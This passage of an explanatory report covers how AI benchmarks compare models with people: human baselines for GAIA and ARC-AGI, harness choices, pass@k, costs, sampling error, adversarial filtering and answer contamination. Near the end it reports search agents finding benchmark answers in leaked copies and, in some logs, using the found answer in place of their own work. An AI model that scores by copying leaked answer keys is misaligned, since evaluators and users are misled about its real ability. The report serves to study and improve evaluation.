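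| Share of people who can solve the task | At least one of ten solves it | At least two of ten solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 20% | 89% | 62% |
| 30% | 97% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% |

A majority vote also raises the score. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right 94% of the time.

*TasteVal* compares the AI with the best human attempt at each task. This standard is demanding, but it rises with the number of people tested. Burnell and colleagues also note that a maximum's margin of error is hard to estimate. They prefer to report the percentage of people that a system outperforms, which shows where it falls between the weakest and strongest people.

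### What GAIA's 92% measures

GAIA's human score comes from the checking stage described earlier and counts only answers to questions that Mialon and colleagues judged valid. For a question to be judged valid, at least one of its two checkers had to agree with its writer, so the score could not have fallen below 50%.

The rule also hides some human failures. If both checkers get a clear question wrong, it looks the same as a faulty question, so the rule removes it along with their two wrong answers. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, this raises a true success rate of 91% to only 92%. But checkers tend to get the same tricky questions wrong, which makes the effect larger.

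On 27% of draft questions, only one checker gave the same answer as the writer. Mialon and colleagues counted about half of these mismatches as mistakes by the checker and the other half as faults in the question. The checkers filled in a form with a field for the cause of a mismatch, so they seem to have helped decide whether they or the question was at fault.

If all of these disagreements had been checkers' mistakes, the human score would have been about 84%. Counting every answer to every draft gives 68.5%, which is certainly too low, since some of the drafts really were faulty. (The published shares actually imply a score of 90% or 91% under GAIA's own rule, slightly below the reported 92%.)

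The group was also small and unusual. Mialon and colleagues do not say how many people wrote and checked the questions, but their percentages for age, sex and education all fit a group of 23. All were graduates based in the United States. The 92% is based on roughly 850 answers, but if so few people gave them, the margin of error is wider than it would be for 850 independent answers.

New testers would probably score lower today, partly because the web has changed. If they were as good as the 2023 checkers but missed every question that the July 2026 audit found defective, they would score about 77% on the public set. They might score higher by matching some of the faulty answers, while a less educated group might do worse on the sound questions. The 92% is best read as the accuracy of careful, experienced web users on questions already shown to be answerable.

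### ARC-AGI-1: from two testers to 1,729

The first human scores on ARC-AGI-1's hidden puzzles came from two people. They scored 97% and 98%, and *ARC Prize 2025* notes that between them they solved every puzzle.

LeGris and colleagues ran a much larger test on the 800 public puzzles, with 1,729 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Most people got five random puzzles, with no time limit. They had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was right. About ten people tried each puzzle. Participants received $10, plus $1 if they had solved a randomly chosen puzzle from their set and described its solution adequately.

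| Puzzles | Average, one attempt | Average, two attempts | Average, three attempts | Solved by at least one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% | 98.8% |
| Public evaluation set | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

Allowing three attempts instead of one raised the average on the evaluation set by 16 points. About a third of people solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, while a sixth solved none.

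Many people left early, including 242 of the 946 who worked on the evaluation set. The average would have been 55.9% if they had failed all their remaining puzzles and 68.9% if they had solved them all. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic, but reporting them is better practice than excluding the dropouts without comment.

The 97% and 64% are not strictly comparable, because the first was measured on the hidden puzzles and the second on the public ones. But Chollet and colleagues say the hidden set generally appears to be harder, so the difference must come mainly from who took the test and how motivated they were.

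### ARC-AGI-2: three averages and a perfect panel

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation ran its own study. It brought 407 people into a conference room, up to 34 at a time, and paid each $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. The foundation kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it, or part of it, within their first two attempts. In the final test sets, two to ten people had tried each puzzle, and at least two had solved it.

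Chollet and colleagues report that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts at all the candidate puzzles, many of which the foundation later dropped. They also report averages, apparently for the puzzles it kept, of 66% across all attempts and 75% when results are grouped by puzzle. The foundation counted any puzzle that someone viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so these averages all include people who looked briefly and moved on.

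GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026, far above the average person's score but below the 100% that the panel reached as a group. The average is the fairer comparison for a single system, because no one person has been shown to solve every puzzle.

### ARC-AGI-3: ten people per game

The foundation tested games for ARC-AGI-3 at a centre in San Francisco, usually three days a week, so that designers could fix a confusing game quickly. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, and the foundation rounded the number to about 500 in later announcements.

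Participants were members of the public, and the foundation did not select them for any skill. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They tried about nine games on average. They had one attempt at each game but could restart the current level. Staff asked them to stop playing a game after 20 minutes and ended the attempt after 30. The foundation gave them the same prompt it gave the AI models and didn't mention ARC Prize or AI testing.

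Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, so people usually gave up long before the time limit. They had other games to try and lost at most a $5 bonus by moving on. A more patient group, or one with only a few games to play, might have done better.

The foundation excluded the sessions of participants who rushed through the games looking for easy ones, and it counted an attempt only if the player took more than 30 actions. Both rules are defensible, but they raise the human success rate by removing failures. On ARC-AGI-2, the five-second rule lowered the rate, so the two tests' success rates aren't directly comparable.

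#### The rule for keeping a game

The foundation required that ten people try each game and at least two finish every level. If fewer than two did, the designers watched recordings to see where players got stuck, then revised the game or dropped it.

Two successes out of ten show that a game is possible for people, but reveal little about how hard it is. They are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The foundation has published the results for the 25 public games, and some examples show how much they vary:

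| Game | People who tried it | People who finished it |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

Across all 25 games, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. The hidden games are harder, so people may finish them less often. Some people who didn't finish came close. In bp35, for example, two people finished all nine levels and seven others completed seven or eight.

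#### What "humans score 100%" means

The ARC Prize Foundation says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two people finished each game, not that anyone finished them all. People played about nine games per session, so hardly anyone can have tried more than a small part of the 135 games. Each AI score published alongside this claim instead measures one system's average action efficiency over all the hidden games.

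momom2, a user of the forum LessWrong, called the contrast between "100%" for people and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose measures that would produce a striking result. From the paper's graphs, and with help from an AI model, momom2 estimated that an average person would score between 40% and 80% under the AI formula. The estimate is rough, but the complaint about comparing two different measures is fair.

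Even so, the gap in March 2026 was real, since the best model scored 0.5%. The uncertainty matters more now because Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the standard harness in December 2026, just above momom2's highest estimate. ARC Prize could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the average human score on the hidden games under the same formula.

#### From the second-best player to the median

At first, the human baseline in the scoring formula was the number of actions the second-best player took on each level. After people and AI systems submitted nearly a million results on the public games, the foundation found that luck had too much influence. On at least one level, players couldn't tell at the start which route was shortest, and one wrong choice put the lowest action count out of reach. A player who reasoned well could therefore lose points to someone who guessed correctly.

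The foundation changed the baseline to the median player and began giving limited credit for beating it. The foundation says the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, for both people and AI.

The new baseline is more representative, but it includes only people who completed the level. On a hard final level, that may be two people out of twelve, as in sp80. The baseline therefore describes a typical successful player, a higher standard than a typical person. About half of the people who complete a level take fewer actions than the median, so beating it on one level is unremarkable, but beating it on 96% of levels, as ARC Prize reported for GPT-6 Astra, is more impressive.

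### When the human score is too low

GAIA's procedure probably raised its human score, but older language benchmarks often understated how well people do. By 2023, AI systems had outscored people on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a well-known collection of language tests, and some researchers called the systems superhuman. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how the benchmark's makers had obtained the human scores.

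On almost every SuperGLUE task, people answered only a small part of the test that the systems took in full. For one set of yes-or-no questions, the human score came from 100 examples, about 3% of the test. Pay also varied widely. Workers on one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which may help explain why systems beat them. Some tasks used a majority vote and others an average, so even the human scores weren't comparable with one another.

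Some of the answer keys were wrong. One question asked what affects the motion of an object, and the key marked "mass of the object" as true but "the object's mass" as false. A careful person will lose a point on this question, but a system trained on similar examples can sometimes learn the habits of the people who wrote the key and match it without understanding the question.

Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language understanding. They added that without properly run tests, nobody could claim people were still better either. They recommended properly training and paying the people tested, describing who they were, and publishing each person's answers so that others could recalculate the score.

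In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines across AI evaluation and published a checklist for designing and reporting them. Romero and colleagues summarise the faults Wei's team found as small or convenient samples, different test questions for people and models, and missing margins of error. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, draws on Wei's review to judge how those papers compare AI with people. It argues that when readers would expect a human baseline and a paper gives none, they can't fully interpret its claim about an AI's ability.

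*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI companies' chemistry and biology tests, sets specific requirements that address similar concerns. A company should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. If it summarises the human and AI results differently, or has no human baseline, it should explain why. Reporting these details helps readers recognise a poor sample, although it can't correct one.

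### Running a sound baseline

1. Decide what the score is meant to show, and recruit people who fit that claim. "Easy for ordinary adults" calls for a broad sample of adults, including people without degrees.
2. Use one group to find and repair faulty tasks, then test a new group on the final version. Count every answer from the new group, including those to questions that turn out to be disputed.
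3. Before testing, fix the time limit, the number of attempts, the rules for excluding people and the main figure to report.
4. Give people the same instructions and tools as the AI, and list any differences. If they may not use AI, supervise them.
5. Pay a fair rate for their time, with a modest bonus for correct answers. Don't let people earn more by skipping hard tasks.
6. Assign tasks at random from the whole test. Start with a pilot to estimate how much answers from the same person resemble one another. For an expected score near 80% and a correlation of 0.2, about 70 people with ten tasks each give a margin of 5 points. To report how hard individual tasks are, have at least 30 people try each one, which still leaves a margin of up to 18 points per task.
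7. Publish the average with its margin of error, the spread between people, the number who dropped out or were excluded, and the individual answers. Give the share of tasks solved by at least two people as a separate figure.

Based on the times recorded in 2023, 70 people answering ten GAIA questions each would need about 120 hours in total. At $30 an hour, paying them would cost less than $4,000.

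## Measuring models and calculating the gap

A model's score depends on the test setup as well as the model. Before comparing a model with people, a tester has to fix the harness, the tools it offers, the number of attempts at each task and the maximum cost of a run. The tester also has to choose whether to report the average run or the best one. Changing the harness alone can move a score by 30 points or more.

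### One model in two harnesses

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs agents on GAIA's 165 public questions and records the cost of each run. Its page *GAIA Benchmark* lists Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two different harnesses at the same high reasoning setting. The model scored 64.2% (106 correct) in the team's own harness, the HAL Generalist Agent, and 35.8% (59 correct) in the other, which is most likely Hugging Face's Open Deep Research. The runs cost $122 and $114, so extra spending doesn't explain the difference.

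A tester also cannot correct for a harness by adding a fixed number of points. OpenAI's o4-mini, also at its high setting, scored 54.5% in the HAL Generalist Agent and 55.8% in what seems to be the same second harness. Claude led o4-mini by 10 points in one harness and trailed it by 20 in the other. Each figure comes from a single run, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A harness's instructions and tool formats probably suit some models better than others, so anyone ranking models should test each model in at least two harnesses.

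### ARC-AGI-3 with and without memory

Reasoning models write out private reasoning before they act. Until the summer of 2026, the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, or about 40 screens, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

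OpenAI objected on 29 July 2026. Its engineers kept the model's private reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argued that a test without these features is a poor guide to what its models can do, because it trains them to work this way and its customers use them this way.

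OpenAI also had a commercial reason to object, because Claude Opus 5 had just set a record of 30.2%. That score isn't comparable to the 38.3% for Sol that The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* put beside it, because Opus 5 played the hidden semi-private games and Sol played the easier public ones.

The ARC Prize Foundation had chosen a plain harness to measure the intelligence of the model rather than that of the people who built a system around it, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer could switch on, as long as testers reported the settings and the cost. He conceded that companies offer different settings, which creates "a potential parity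 issue".

ARC Prize's testing policy now includes two conditions. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only its own notes, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's memory features. ARC Prize reports the results separately because the Standard harness compares models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the features designed for it.

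ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
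| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The well-known scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best from each harness, but they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every effort level. On the game and effort combinations that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

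Astra needed both a better model and a better harness to reach 99.9%. News reports often compare that score with Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that Astra's score was obtained with the adapter and Sol's with the standard harness. That correction was needed, but the article's title understates the model's contribution. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, 55 points more than Sol, and the adapter then added 37. With similar memory features, Sol reached only 38.3%, on easier games.

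By December 2026 other companies' models had paired scores too. Most of the figures below come from Faisal. Claude's adapter score comes from ARC Prize's published results, which don't label the harness but match the other models' known adapter scores.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
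| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

With the adapter, the three models score within 2.5 points of one another. In the standard harness, their scores are 31 points apart and the order is different, so the standard harness is now more useful for comparing companies.

The standard harness is a worse choice for comparing models with people. Human players remember what they tried and why, while a model in the standard harness loses most of that information. The model can keep written notes, which the foundation's human testers could not do. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning, probably more completely than human memory would. Neither setup matches human conditions exactly, but the adapter is closer, since few people could learn an unfamiliar game if they forgot their reasoning after every move.

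OpenAI estimated from the official logs of play that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games under the same formula. Sol scored 35 points below that in the official harness and 10 points below it with its memory restored, so most of the apparent gap between humans and the model in July 2026 came from the harness. Astra's best scores are above 48% in both harnesses, and on harder games, so the choice of harness probably no longer determines whether the best models beat the average tester.

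### How extra attempts raise a score

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a system solves in a single attempt. Pass@*k* is the share that it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The table applies this to three imaginary systems. The first two both have GPT-4's 2023 GAIA score of 15%.

| System | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
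|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% chance on every task | 15% | 28% | 56% | 80% |
| 30% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 15% | 26% | 42% | 49% |
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |

With 16 attempts, the first system would reach 93% and appear to beat GAIA's human testers without having improved. Real systems behave more like the second one, because they fail some tasks no matter how many attempts they get. When Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested the programming model Codex in 2021, it solved 28.8% of their problems in one attempt and 70.2% in a hundred. If all the problems had been equally hard for Codex, it would have solved practically all of them in a hundred attempts.

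Results of this kind still appear. Willison notes that OpenAI reported 99.2% for GPT-6 Astra "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what compiled programs do. Astra's pass@1 could be anywhere from 70% to nearly 99.2%, since a system that fails 30% of the time fails four times in a row 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴).

Pass@*k* is a fair measure when the user can tell which attempt worked. A programmer can run tests on ten versions of a program and keep the one that passes. Somebody who asks an assistant a GAIA question and gets ten different answers has no such test. A system may make several attempts and pick one itself without seeing the answer key, as Simular's agent did on OSWorld. The result counts as a single attempt by a system that costs more to run.

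Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema that scored about 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They first ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the games, then had Claude Fable 5 replay any game with a score below 80, and kept the higher score. They disclose this rule, but no player could follow it, because the score depends on human action counts that players never see. The result is closer to a pass@2 for two models together than to the score of one agent playing once.

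People also score higher with extra attempts. On ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, a second attempt raised the human average by 12 points. On ARC-AGI-2, the human standard allowed two attempts, according to the essay *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, so a fair comparison must also allow models two.

For an assistant that has to work every time, the opposite measure is more useful. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench introduced pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. A system that is right 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, succeeds in all four of four attempts only 41% of the time. Agents with similar average accuracy can differ widely in consistency. On Princeton's reliability page, *Benchmark: GAIA*, two agents have accuracies of 62.8% and 68.5% but score 0.60 and 0.84 for producing the same outcome in repeated runs.

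Reporting only the best run inflates a score much as pass@*k* does, though by less. Suppose a system has a 64% chance of answering each of GAIA's 165 public questions correctly. Its score will have a standard deviation of 3.7 points between runs, and the best of ten runs will average about 70%. The effect is smaller for real agents because they get many of the same questions right every time, but a developer who publishes the best of ten runs should still say so and give the average.

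### Spending and time

Using more computing power can also raise a model's score. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the foundation's $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing (Chollet's announcement, quoted in Willison 2024). The test had 100 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), so the extra computing produced about 12 more correct answers. A table that listed o3 only once, at either score, would not show how its score changes with computing power, which is what a buyer most needs to know.

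In a September 2026 copy of the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, ARC Prize notes that the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. All twelve of Astra's runs cost more than that, so ARC Prize has either made an exception or left an old note in place. It also marks a task as wrong when a model doesn't produce an answer, so developers can't raise their average by leaving out runs that crashed.

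The most accurate entry on Princeton's GAIA leaderboard is Claude Opus 4, which scored 64.8% at a cost of $666. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered one fewer question correctly, scoring 64.2% at a cost of $122.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's better run cost about $1.16 per correct answer. GAIA's annotators took 10.5 minutes per question on average, so at $30 an hour a correct human answer would cost about $5.70. However, more than a third of the model's answers were wrong, and paying someone to identify them would add to its cost.

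People cost less than Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. People finished only 42% of their plays of the public games, so each game that a person finished cost about $35 with the bonus, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost. The difference would be somewhat smaller on the hidden games, which are harder for people. The foundation also calculated that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain costs less than a tenth of a cent per game, but that figure leaves out the tester's pay.

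### From two scores to a gap

There are three ways to measure the gap between the human score of 92% on GAIA and GPT-4's 15%. The difference is 77 percentage points. The error ratio is the model's error rate divided by the human one, 85 ÷ 8, so GPT-4 made about 10.6 times as many mistakes as humans. The odds ratio is the human odds of success divided by the model's, (92 ÷ 8) ÷ (15 ÷ 85), or about 65.

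| System | Score | Gap in points | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with plugins | 15% | 77 | 10.6 | 65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, second harness | 35.8% | 56 | 8.0 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, HAL Generalist Agent | 64.2% | 28 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| An imaginary system | 90% | 2 | 1.25 | 1.3 |

(Princeton used only the public questions, so the two middle rows are approximate.)

The difference in points is the easiest to understand, but it counts a rise from 50% to 55% the same as a rise from 90% to 95%, even though the first removes a tenth of the errors and the second removes half. People who have to check an assistant's work will notice errors, so the error ratio is the better measure once scores are high. The odds ratio describes the same gap whether the tester counts successes or failures, but few readers have a feel for how large an odds ratio of 65 is.

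Both ratios depend heavily on the human baseline. GAIA's human score would have been about 84% if every disagreement between the two checkers had been a checker's mistake (see the previous section). The gap would then shrink only from 77 points to 69, but the error ratio would halve to 5.3 and the odds ratio would fall to 30. When the human score is near 100%, the ratios become useless because a single question can double them, and a perfect score makes the odds infinite. A sensible report gives both scores and the difference, and adds the error ratio when the human baseline is reliable.

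### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks its makers might have written. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the previous section's formula for the 95% margin of error reduces to

1.96 × √[ *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* ].

For a score of 92% on GAIA's 300 hidden questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 300), or about 3 points. On the 165 public questions it is about 4. The 77-point gap of 2023 was far larger than either margin. The best reported GAIA score in June 2026, 93.36%, is 1.4 points above the human baseline, a difference that sampling error alone could explain.

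The margin of error grows when a tester splits the results into smaller groups. Princeton's leaderboard has only 26 questions at GAIA's hardest level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Claude Opus 4 there by 57.7% to 42.3%, a difference of four questions (15 against 11). The margin of error on each score is about 19 points. ARC-AGI-3's 55 semi-private games are also a small sample. If a model either plays a game well or gets stuck early, the margin of error on a score of 62.7% is close to 13 points.

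When two systems answer the same questions, a tester can measure the gap between them more precisely by looking only at the questions where one was right and the other wrong. Suppose system A gets 276 of 300 right and system B gets 266, a lead of 3.3 points. If they answered different sets of questions, the margin of error on that lead would be 4.7 points, so the lead could be luck. If they answered the same set, and A alone was right on 14 questions while B alone was right on 4, the margin would be about 2.7 points and the lead is probably real. This calculation can't be done from the two overall percentages, which is a good reason to publish results for each question.

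These margins don't include the effect of the harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 35.8% has a margin of about 7 points, but using a different harness changed the score by 28 points.

### Keeping only the tasks that models fail

Many benchmark makers run their draft tasks through current models and drop the ones the models solve. This practice, called adversarial filtering, makes a benchmark harder without anyone having to think of harder tasks, but it also biases the first scores.

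Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 1,000 draft tasks, and the benchmark's makers keep the roughly 500 it fails. Its score on those tasks is 0% by construction. If the makers run the same model again, it will score about 50%, because it failed those tasks by chance and its odds on each haven't changed. Keeping only tasks the model fails several times in a row wouldn't lower its score on a new run, since every task is equally hard for it. Repeated filtering does lower that score when tasks differ in difficulty. If the model's chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it will score about 33% after one round of filtering, 25% after two and 20% after three.

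BrowseComp's question writers checked that OpenAI's o1 could not answer their questions, yet o1 scored 9.9% on the finished test.

Selecting for human success adds the opposite bias, raising the human score. If a person and a model each have a 50% chance of solving every task, and a benchmark keeps only the tasks that the person solved and the model failed, the gap is 100 points in the selection run but averages zero when both are retested. No real benchmark is this extreme, but ARC-AGI-3 required that at least two people finish each game, and GAIA's human score comes from the same answers that decided which questions were valid. The remedy is to test both people and models again on the final set.

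HellaSwag, a 2019 test of choosing the most sensible ending to an everyday scene, is the best-known benchmark built by adversarial filtering. Rowan Zellers and colleagues used one language model to write wrong endings and trained another, BERT, to tell them from the real ones. They repeatedly replaced the wrong endings that BERT spotted with new ones to make the test harder for it. BERT scored 47.3% on the finished test, against 95.6% for people. People also checked the endings, so the questions made sense to human readers, but BERT's low score was partly a result of the filtering.

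Samuel Bowman and George Dahl argued in 2021 that a benchmark should cover everything a task requires, but using a model to filter examples removes whatever that model already does well. A later model could then be worse at those things without anyone noticing. The same year, Jason Phang and colleagues tested the approach by filtering existing language tests with 18 different models. Stronger filter models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the systems tested could change with the choice of filter. Filtering also favoured examples on which human annotators disagreed.

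A model will usually "fail" a question whose recorded answer is wrong, so faulty questions survive the filter, which explains that last finding. Suppose 5% of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong answer key and a model solves 80% of the sound ones. It fails 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so 21% of the questions kept are faulty. Something like this may have happened to Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only questions that leading models failed. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions.

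Benchmark makers who use models to filter tasks should name those models and mark their scores, because a model that wasn't used in the filtering has an advantage over one that was. They should also keep a random sample of the draft tasks from before filtering. If a new model improves on the filtered tasks but not on that sample, its progress may be narrower than the headline score suggests.

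## When answers leak

A well-chosen harness and an honest count of attempts don't help if the agent can get the answers. Contamination means that a system has access to a benchmark's tasks or answers, and it can happen in three ways. A model may have learned the answers from its training data, an agent with a browser may find them on the web during the test, or the test software may expose them, for example in the instructions that the harness gives the agent.

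### Answers in the training data

Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to resist memorisation because its answers did not appear in plain text on the web and were too exact for a model to produce by accident. If a model did memorise the benchmark, people could write new questions by the same method.

This protection applied mainly to models trained before GAIA came out. The team published the validation set's 165 questions and answers online, where anyone collecting training data could pick them up. Mialon and colleagues foresaw this and wrote that GAIA was likely to decay in two ways, through "catastrophic contamination" of training data and through the loss of web pages.

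Test questions can also enter training data through a company's own product. The company behind the office agent Leni trains some of its smaller models on what users type. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* reports that a scan of 30,104 user messages found four that matched test questions almost word for word, including two GAIA questions. Staff had typed them in while trying out the product. The company says it leaves staff accounts out of its training data, but a company that never ran such a scan would not know if test questions had entered its data this way.

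Models can also answer many questions from general knowledge, without having seen the benchmark. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave six recent models the questions from GAIA, BrowseComp, a Chinese version of BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam, without any tools. The models answered between 20% and 62% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, depending on the model and the benchmark, and 39% on average. Some of these answers may come from leaked copies and others from facts the models had learned. In both cases, a correct answer is weak evidence that an agent can search.

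To test search separately from memory, the same researchers wrote 335 questions that each depend on a little-known fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored 28% to 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops in its results range from 14 to 36 points and average 29. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions were probably not much harder to search for. Much of the models' apparent search ability on BrowseComp therefore seems to have been prior knowledge, though the results can't show how much of it came from leaked answers and how much from facts learned legitimately.

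*Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) tried a cheaper method on GAIA itself. A language model wrote three slightly altered versions of each of the 165 validation questions, so that a memorised answer would be wrong. An agent called Co-Sight then supplied the reference answers, and a script removed the questions without a meaningful answer, leaving 378.

No person confirmed those answers, so if Co-Sight was wrong, an agent that answered correctly would lose a point. The script also kept about 80% of the altered questions at Levels 1 and 2 but only 58% at Level 3, which makes the new set easier than the original. The new set could reveal that an agent had memorised GAIA's answers, but it is a poor measure of the agent's ability.

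### GAIA's leaked answers

Some developers noticed that Bing had indexed the dataset's Hugging Face page and was showing GAIA's validation answers in its search results. For example, a search for the title of a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon returned the GAIA question about that paper, along with the answer. An agent could find the answer by accident on its first search, without opening a page.

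GAIA's maintainers require people to accept conditions before they can see the dataset's files. This keeps search engines out but doesn't remove existing copies. When Leni's makers audited their agent's GAIA runs from March and April 2026, they looked for web addresses known to carry GAIA material, including the files of another web benchmark and of an online course about agents. Such addresses turned up in 25 of 803 runs, affecting 12 questions. In nearly all cases the address appeared in a list of search results and the agent had not opened the page, but the list itself can contain an answer, as the Bing case showed.

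The maintainers also stopped accepting scores on the validation set. They call that ranking "no longer informative" on GAIA's leaderboard page, but don't give a date or mention leaks, so high scores may also have been a reason. A near-perfect validation score would now be suspicious because, by anivenu's count, 27 of the 165 questions are defective.

GAIA's makers have never published the answers to the 300 hidden questions, and the leak did not expose them. The best score on those questions in June 2026, 93.36%, therefore can't have come from copying the answers that Bing displayed.

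Hidden answers protect only against copying from the official key, so they don't prove that a score is clean. Anyone who accepts the conditions can see the questions, work out the answers, and post them or train a model on them. A submission is just a file of answers, so you can't tell from it whether an agent or a person found each one. Developers can also train on similar tasks, which the next section covers. None of this is evidence against any particular entry.

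Running the same system on both sets is a useful check, since a much higher score on the public questions would suggest a leak. But the sets are so small that, for scores near 80%, a difference of up to about 8 points could be due to chance.

### How often agents find the answers

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. Search-time contamination occurs when an agent's search turns up clues to an answer that come from the benchmark itself. Users' own questions don't usually have an answer key online, so a score that depends on one is a poor predictor of how well the agent will serve them.

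Researchers at the data company Scale AI tested three Perplexity search agents on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They recorded every source the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if any source was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face.

| Benchmark | Questions on which agents retrieved a copy |
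|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 1.0–1.2% |
| GPQA | 1.9–4.2% |

The paper's summary figure of about 3% fits Humanity's Last Exam well but is too high for SimpleQA. In some logs, the agent noted that it had found the answer in a dataset and used that answer instead of its own calculation.

Contaminated questions might simply be easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak raised the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by about half a point (3.4% of 15). That matters only when two systems have nearly the same score, but the estimate covers only leaks on Hugging Face. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, which suggests that later pages on other sites were helping too. The date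 filter isn't fully reliable because it depends on the dates listed on web pages.

In the same tests, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues suspect these companies' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. A leak can therefore favour one company's agent over another's for reasons unrelated to ability.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond Hugging Face and distinguishes three degrees of leak. In the mildest, search results include the address of a site that hosts benchmarks or exam questions. In the next, the agent opens a page containing the question but not the answer. In the worst, the page contains both. The researchers tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent on six sets of medical questions, many of them from professional exams that revision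 websites had copied for years.

On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent opened a page with both the question and its answer for 24% of the questions. On MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, its provisional answer was correct in 8% of cases when it reached such a page and in 90% one step later. The 8% is low partly because the method counts having no provisional answer yet as an error. Seeing only a benchmark's web address did not reliably help, and neither did finding the question without its answer.

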